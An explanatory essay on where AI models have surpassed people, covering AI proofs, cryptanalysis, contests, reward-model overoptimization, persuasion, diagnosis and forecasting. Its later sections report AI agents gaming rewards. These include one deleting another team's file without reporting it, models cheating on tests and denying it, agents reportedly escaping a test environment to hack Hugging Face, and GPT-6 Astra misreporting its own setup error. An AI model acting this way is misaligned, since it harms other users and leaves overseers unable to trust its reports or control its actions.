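The strong nuclear force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and particles called gluons carry it. Physicists describe gluons with a quantum version of a type of theory that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). Calculations with the theory agree well with experiments. But nobody had proved that these calculations rest on a mathematically well-defined theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), though mathematicians had done this for simpler theories in two and three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. This is one of the institute's seven "Millennium" problems, each of which carries the same prize.

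On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof of the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem for the pure theory, which has gluons but no quarks. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data and says it asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, took on the Yang–Mills proof.

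The expert committee mainly checked what Lean can't. Lean settles whether a formal proof is valid, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. So experts helped make the claim precise and reach the verdict, but they didn't contribute to the proof itself.

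The committee also found that the construction rests on earlier work that the submission doesn't properly acknowledge. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and the result still counts as super-strong because no person had completed the construction. But it does mean that the model's proof went less far beyond the best human work than the announcement suggested.

A similar mismatch can arise between a formal proof and its written explanation. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released with an earlier result, on fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. The Lean proof can still be valid, but readers of the written proof may be following an argument that no computer has checked.

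### Breaking a signature scheme and tracing a seed

Codebreaking is also easy to check, since a stolen key can be tested. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000.

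Halving the strength of a key that should take $2^{128}$ steps to break reduces the work to $2^{64}$ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one's messages were at risk.

The attack beat everything the reviewers had found, which is a very strong result on this one question. But experts divide their attention among many candidates, so two years of review may include less than two years of full-time work on any one of them. Anthropic's figures also leave out how much the researcher contributed, which could range from choosing the target to spotting the promising lead.

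A second case concerned the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people searched for the phrase without success. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

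A clock that counts seconds has only about 32 million possible values in a year, so anyone who guesses the right generator can try them all quickly. An exact match with such a long number would be almost impossible to get by chance. The hard part was guessing the generator. The human searchers had a plausible but wrong clue, and getting past it took a fresh idea rather than unusual skill with elliptic curves.

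### Programming contests

Programming contests compare models with people more directly, because everyone gets the same problems and usually the same amount of time. A set of hidden tests decides whether each program works or how well it does. These are four results from 2025:

| Contest | Model's result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division (July) | OpenAI's model came second | First, about 9.5% ahead |
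| International Olympiad in Informatics (August) | OpenAI's system would have come sixth | Five contestants did better |
| ICPC World Finals, for university teams (September) | OpenAI's models solved 12 of 12 problems, Google DeepMind's solved 10 | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (December) | Sakana AI's agent came first with 848,373,282 points | 847,674,723 points |

OpenAI said it used general-purpose reasoning models for the olympiad and the ICPC and hadn't trained one for either contest. At the olympiad, the only scaffolding chose which programs to submit and sent them to the judging system. At the ICPC, GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one. Google DeepMind's system ran several copies of Gemini that wrote programs, tested them and improved them using each other's attempts. Google had also trained the model on hard programming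 problems with reinforcement learning. Neither company published enough detail to show how much each part of its method contributed.

A perfect score at the ICPC beats the best team, which is the strong grade. DeepMind's system also solved a problem that no university team solved. However, the people who set the problems had already solved them, and plenty of other programmers could have done so with more than five hours. The models' advantage was speed, and their rivals were students sharing one computer among three people, not the best professional programmers.

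Heuristic contests don't have this drawback, since no one knows the best possible score. Contestants look for good answers to a problem too large to solve exactly, such as planning a factory's production. Sakana AI's agent, a scaffold around models from other companies, won its contest against about 800 entrants. It won by only 0.08%, and the result of a single contest depends partly on who enters and whether the problem suits them. A human finalist had clearly beaten OpenAI's model in July, so the two results together suggest that models drew level with the best people at this kind of programming during the second half of 2025.

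### What models haven't solved

People and AI have now settled three of the seven Millennium problems. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down after starting from a smooth flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution in November. The Riemann hypothesis was the third problem to be settled.

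The Taiwanese outlet Yam News reported that four Millennium Prize problems were still open in late November: P versus NP, the mass gap, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI had published partial results on the last two. These four may still be within the reach of models. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and forecasters with good track records gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

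The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows a different kind of limit. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. One solution is $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The straight line that touches the curve at this point meets it again at $x = 1.29$, $y = 0.383$, which is a solution in fractions, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the solutions in whole numbers or fractions. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank.

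Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to 32. Each new curve beats everything people had found, so in a narrow sense it is super-strong. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), the searches use a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. As with many of AlphaEvolve's constructions, the AI pushed a known method further and faster than people had. A rank of 32 also does little to answer whether ranks can grow without limit, because more examples can't prove that they do.

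Reported successes on open problems are also a biased sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and have little reason to list the ones they fail on. A model that solves one open problem in a hundred can produce many impressive results in a year and still be unlikely to solve any particular problem that someone needs solved.

### Is this more than recombination?

One could play down these results by saying that the models only recombine ideas they learned from people, and there is good evidence that they rely heavily on such ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that on a very early look the Riemann proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. He also notes that Alpöge and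 Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the approaches experts expected to work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on earlier work that it does not credit.

A related result on fluids gives a more detailed example. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make the equations of a fluid break down by repeatedly adding small, rapid waves to an existing flow. The existing flow amplifies each new wave until the wave takes over, and then the next one can start. Their construction needed an outside force on the fluid that wasn't perfectly smooth. In September 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, got the method to work with a smooth force, which Tao called "a remarkable achievement". The overall strategy was human, and AI helped overcome an obstacle that had stopped the people who invented it.

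This objection applies to most human mathematics too. Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with a method that Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing, and few mathematicians think less of the proof for that. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers made a similar point about an OpenAI model's first famous result, in May 2026. The model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than $n$. Gowers observed that the model had used some "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody had credited, or should credit, the solution itself to a human.

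Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need either new mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. By that standard, combining known ideas can be some of the most valuable work a mathematician does. It can also be very hard. Thousands of experts had access to the same literature as the models and did not find the combination that worked.

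Some of the results are hard to describe as recombination. OpenAI's October announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the problem of setting each of $n$ variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions, each on up to three variables, is satisfied. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis is that the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. If it is false, then for every $\delta$ above zero there is a method whose time grows no faster than $2^{\delta n}$. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that researchers had long accepted the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers assumed it. A model that only imitated experts would therefore have accepted it too.

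The same announcement included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus. People had proved it only in two dimensions. According to 杨, the key step was a new auxiliary equation. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 cites, thinks the VP ≠ VNP work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had.

The dispute over originality matters little for the human-emulation ceiling, because the ceiling was supposed to limit the quality of answers, and a new combination of old ideas can be better than any answer a person has given. These theorems combine far more than the two facts that a small model combined in the experiment with fictional people, though the models that found them had almost certainly learned from more than imitation.

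Originality affects how far the progress can go. If models can only combine what people have already worked out, they should eventually use up the combinations that solve important problems, and progress would again depend on people for new material. Models that can invent their own concepts would not depend on people in this way. The results so far don't show which is true, because people posed all the problems in advance. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many say chess and Go have been. Unlike a board game, mathematics has no fixed rules for what is worth proving, and part of a mathematician's work is to invent the definitions and questions that others take up.

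The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof might contain such an invention. Experts couldn't understand Alpöge's short outline of the argument, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean version was the only reason to take the argument seriously. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects it to take years to extract the ideas.

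## What happens where success cannot be checked automatically?

The proof checker Lean can check a proof of 17 million lines, but no program can check whether a diagnosis is right, a story is good or a research plan is worth following. Developers need a substitute for the checker to train a model or search among its answers in these areas. On current evidence, models trained with such substitutes have surpassed many ordinary professionals, but it is much less clear that they have surpassed the best.

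The best-known substitute is a reward model trained on human ratings, like the one for the Reddit summaries.

A rubric splits the judgement into parts. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses 5,000 medical conversations. For these, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria and gave each one a number of points. If the criteria for a question are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, an answer that meets all but the last scores 80%. A rubric can also take points off, for example for dangerous advice. But an answer can get full marks and still be bad in a way the doctors didn't think to list.

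During training, another language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. It can grade thousands of answers in minutes, but it makes mistakes, and training on its grades rewards answers that exploit those mistakes.

Real outcomes are harder to game. An election forecast turns out right or wrong, however well the forecaster argued for it. But a forecaster may wait months for a single result, whereas AlphaGo Zero got millions in three days. Outcomes are also noisy, since a patient can recover despite the wrong treatment.

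### How optimising a substitute goes wrong

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push increasingly hard for a high score from a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights replaced the human raters. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the answers' true quality.

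They tried both finetuning, with reinforcement learning, and a simple scaffold called best-of-$n$, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. For best-of-$n$, true quality followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection moves the output from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality changes like this:

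| Answers to choose from | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score keeps rising throughout the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally allowed more improvement before the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

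Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore always raises average quality, though by only half the increase in score. For quality to fall, the very highest scores have to go disproportionately to bad answers, perhaps because the reward model overrates answers that are long and confident.

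So the shape of the curve depends on which mistakes the substitute makes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same amount to every answer's score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. In another example from the paper, changing only the prompt raised the measured agreement between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model copied the references' vocabulary. The model became no more precise at finding defects, which was the actual task.

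Sometimes quality hardly improves before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. The model's reward rose over the whole run, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. By the end, it got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

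More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the earlier experiment with a 70-billion-weight model in place of the human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the developer lets the output move from the original model's (the $d^2$ of the formula above), the best achievable gain grows roughly as

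$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation has no reliable signal to follow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons, $M$, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The measurements fit this formula very well, but they fit plain $\log M$ almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used neither human raters nor actual reinforcement learning.

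A developer can also collect new ratings as the model changes, so that the reward model learns to recognize the model's latest ways of exploiting it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round of ratings helps less than the one before.

Relying on human ratings does not set a fixed limit at human level, because people can recognise answers better than the ones they would write. But the ratings contain limited information, and past a certain point a higher score no longer means a better answer.

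### When human answers are the truth

Tests of whether a model has surpassed people have a similar problem. Many benchmarks use human answers as the answer key, so, as Cunningham points out, we wouldn't know if a model did surpass us.

Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no questions and the person who wrote the answer key was right 90% of the time. A second person who is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes would agree with the key 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). A model that is always right would score 90%. A model that has learned to predict the key, mistakes included, would score 100%, so the benchmark would rank it above the model that is always right. BIRD's faulty reference queries had the same effect on database questions.

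Cunningham suggests that when a model beats the human score on such a test, it is usually because its answers are more consistent than people's, or because the human score comes from amateurs and the answer key from experts. Some questions can be settled only by human judgement. A sentence means what people take it to mean, so no model can understand ordinary language better than everyone does. Whether a scan shows a tumour doesn't depend on human judgement in this way, because a biopsy can prove all the radiologists wrong.

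Better studies compare a model with people on equal terms. They either score both against an independent answer, such as what later happened, or have judges compare the two pieces of work without knowing which one the model produced.

### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by whether people change their minds. In 2023 Cunningham reviewed six studies of persuasive text and found that models were about as persuasive as average people, with no clear sign that they were more persuasive.

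By 2025 a model was clearly more persuasive than one group of people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 people. Some participants answered questions while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. Claude was more persuasive than the humans for both right and wrong answers.

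Claude had no special finetuning for persuasion and no scaffold beyond its instructions. The human persuaders were paid online participants, not salespeople or campaigners, so Claude's performance was superhuman only in the weak sense. People's answers to quiz questions about facts they don't know are also easier to influence than their firm political beliefs.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Methods that optimised a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the model's size or information about the person it was talking to. One of the most effective methods used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies,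 which counts as scaffolding here because it doesn't change the model's weights. The experiment didn't include human persuaders, so it doesn't show how the models compare with a professional.

The more persuasive versions also made more false claims. A reward for changing minds doesn't penalise a falsehood that works.

### Forecasting

Forecasts can be checked, but only after a wait for the outcome. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not), so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast for an event that occurs scores $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

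In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Leading models have improved a lot since that comparison, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead.

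A developer can train a forecaster on events that have already happened but that the model hasn't read about. This only works if no news of the results leaks into the model's data. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used this method in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), with questions from an online prediction market. The training made a model with 14 billion weights about as accurate as OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that finetuning on real outcomes helps, though they compared it with another model and not with superforecasters.

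Other forecasting systems rely mainly on scaffolding. They have a model search the news, make several separate forecasts and average them.

### Medical diagnosis

The largest reported lead over doctors comes from a Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The doctor or model starts with a short description of the patient and must ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis. Another language model supplies the findings, and a model judge compares the diagnosis with the published one.

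| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 in a scaffold | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 in a more expensive version of the scaffold | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The scaffold had o3 play a panel of doctors, with one listing possible diagnoses, another choosing tests, another looking for evidence against the leading idea, and so on. For o3, it mainly saved money. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average across the models tested.

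The 20% figure understates doctors' ability. The doctors were generalists from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, and they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In practice, most of them would have sent such patients to a specialist. The journal also chooses these cases because they are unusual, which favours a model trained on text about many rare diseases. The result shows a wide lead over the average generalist working alone, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model compares with the best specialist for each case.

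Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested o1 on more ordinary patients in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They gave it the written records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital, as the records stood at different stages of the visit. At the first stage, when the staff knew least, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced hospital doctors. Other doctors marked the diagnoses without knowing where they came from. o1 had neither medical finetuning nor a special scaffold, so general training accounts for the whole lead. But the doctors, like o1, had only the written records, and couldn't see or examine the patients as they normally would.

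Tao Tu and colleagues finetuned Google's medical model AMIE partly on simulated consultations, in which models played the doctor, the patient and a critic. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), actors with 159 invented medical histories consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 criteria. Doctors rarely consult by text chat, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

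### Creative writing

In one study of creative writing, language models lost to skilled writers before finetuning and beat them after it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of a famous author. Readers, including trained writers and members of the public, then chose between a human passage and an AI one without knowing which was which.

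The researchers first used ordinary chatbots with detailed prompts and examples of the author's work. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then finetuned ChatGPT on one author's complete works at a time, at a median cost of $81 per author. These are the experts' preferences as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours the AI:

| | Prompted chatbots | Finetuned ChatGPT |
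|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Software that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the finetuned ones. Finetuning seems to have removed stock phrases and other habits that readers had noticed and disliked.

This finetuning was pure imitation, with no reward for pleasing readers. A model imitating one excellent author beat trained writers attempting the same imitation, which fits Cunningham's point that a model can do well by copying the right person. The result doesn't show that the model wrote better than the author it copied, because the readers never compared the two. Writing a short passage in someone else's style is also much easier than writing a novel with an original voice. The result is evidence that a model can get close to the top of human writing, but hardly any evidence that it can go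 beyond it.

### A research group's own work

All these comparisons use short, neatly defined tasks. Epoch AI instead tested models on the jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

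Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but they were weakest at judging ideas and results. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for scaffolds and training loops in which a model judges its own answers.

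An earlier round in October 2026 used 11 tasks, according to Stewart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from that round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, when its own setup had caused them. A program that only checked whether the experiment had run would have missed this mistake.

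A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the model may have met mostly the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. However, they removed one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. The finding that no output met Epoch's standard therefore partly reflects which tasks were left in the test. The sample is also small and comes from a single employer.

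The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. The professional's work was still better on more than four in five projects. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

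### Can a model outgrow its supervisors?

If models do become better than people at this kind of work, people will have to train them on judgements that are worse than the models' own. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI, with a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. They finetuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, mistakes included, and finetuned a much stronger model on those labels. To measure the result, they compared it with the same strong model finetuned on correct answers:

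$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of answers right, and a strong model gets 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. With the weak labels, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. If it had only copied the weak model's answers, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

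In almost every test, the strong model outperformed its supervisor. When trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions. This is probably because GPT-4 had already learned how to answer them in pre-training, so the labels mainly showed it which task to do, and the task was easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. Rewarding the strong model during training for keeping its confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the recovered share to nearly 80%.

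The results were worse in the settings most relevant to superhuman models. On chess puzzles, the strong model recovered almost none of the performance gap when its supervisor was very weak, and with the same supervisor, larger models recovered a smaller share. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward models do this task, so one trained on weak human judgements may not judge much better than the people who supplied them. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models.

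A later study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025), used no supervisor. The model labeled questions itself, looking for a set of labels that were consistent with each other and easy to predict from one another. On some tests of truthfulness and mathematics, finetuning on these labels worked about as well as finetuning on correct answers. Another test was to guess from a blog post whether its author was a man or a woman, which people get right about 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% after training on its own labels, much better than after training on people's labels.

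So a model can exceed its supervisors, and imperfect human labels don't necessarily limit it to human level. But both methods bring out abilities that the model must already have from pre-training. Wen and colleagues found that their method doesn't work for concepts the model hasn't already learned. Checking the results is also a problem. The researchers could tell that the strong model was right because they had the correct answers, but nobody would have a correct answer to compare with a superhuman response to an open-ended question.

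### How often models game the reward

More capable models can find more ways to score well without doing the task. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents do this. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

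These are some of the results, including figures that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports from the same test:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
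| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that more capable models don't inevitably game rewards more, since two of the strongest models have some of the lowest rates. Training also affects the rate. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. It also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated far more often than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family with much less reinforcement learning.

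A cheating rate measured on one test may not hold on another. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). InternetUA reports that in the same month a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

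Even a cheating rate of 0.8% can matter when software makes thousands of attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, because on a hard problem the attempts that cheat may outnumber the honest solutions. Gray Swan could count the cheating because it designed the scenarios and knew what an honest solution looked like. Someone reading a research plan or a medical opinion may not know that, and asking the model isn't reliable either, since most of the models that the UK institute caught cheating would not admit it when asked.

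## What decides which domains are affected first?

Models have gone furthest past people where a computer can check the answers. The best-known attempt to generalize this is the "verifier's law". Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as sudoku. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) retells the argument with examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a scientist can quickly think of a hypothesis that takes years to test.

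According to the law, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei gives five conditions for an easy check:

1. The answer is objectively right or wrong.
2. A check takes only seconds.
3. The checker can handle many answers at once.
4. The result closely tracks the answer's real quality.
5. The score is graded, so it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

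The speed of checking matters because training takes many attempts. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million. If each check takes one second, a thousand machines can check them all in an hour and a half. If each attempt were a business decision that took a month to show results, a thousand companies would need about 440 years.

Noise also makes it harder to tell which strategy works better. If one strategy succeeds for 50% of companies and another for 55%, someone would have to try each on about 1,600 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

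Training needs a graded score even when a task meets all the other conditions. For example, a computer can test a guess at a 128-bit encryption key almost instantly and without error. But a guess with 127 correct bits fails just like any other wrong guess, so training has no partial success to reinforce.

Training is also harder for tasks that are long, physical or dependent on private knowledge. A long task allows fewer attempts in the same time, and a single reward at the end has to cover more steps. Physical work is slow to practise because a robot can't run a thousand times faster than real time, except in a simulation that may not match the world. Practice on public problems can't supply private knowledge, such as why a company dropped a product five years ago.

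People can change some of these conditions. NOTA6 mentions preparing an answer key for contest mathematics and a set of tests for a program. Similarly, Lean lets a computer check proofs that experts used to spend months checking.

A checker used in training also has to handle any answer the model produces, which may include answers that nobody writing honestly would have produced. This can be harder than writing a correct answer. For example, a programmer can write a program that obviously stops, but no checker can decide correctly for every possible program whether it stops.

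### What the verifier's law leaves out

Wei's law is about training towards a reward and doesn't cover what a model learns by imitation. Medicine fails most of his conditions, yet o1 diagnosed emergency patients from their records better than two experienced doctors did, without any medical finetuning. People have written an enormous amount about medicine. It seems likely that the amount of good text on a subject largely decides how soon models get near human level, while how easily answers can be checked matters more for how soon they go well beyond it.

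The law is also hard to test because checkable work differs from other work in many ways. AI companies employ programmers and sell to programmers, so they would probably have worked hard on programming even if it were harder to check. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so progress may look fastest on those tasks partly because people measure it there.

One analysis of METR's data tried to test such factors directly. GPT-5.4 graded software tasks on about 25 features, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score. The analysis then tested whether four other models did better on tasks with each feature than the tasks' length predicted. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures. Because all of METR's tasks were graded automatically,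 the analysis couldn't compare checkable work with uncheckable work, which is the comparison that matters most for the law.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

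$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length $h$ has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is not how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

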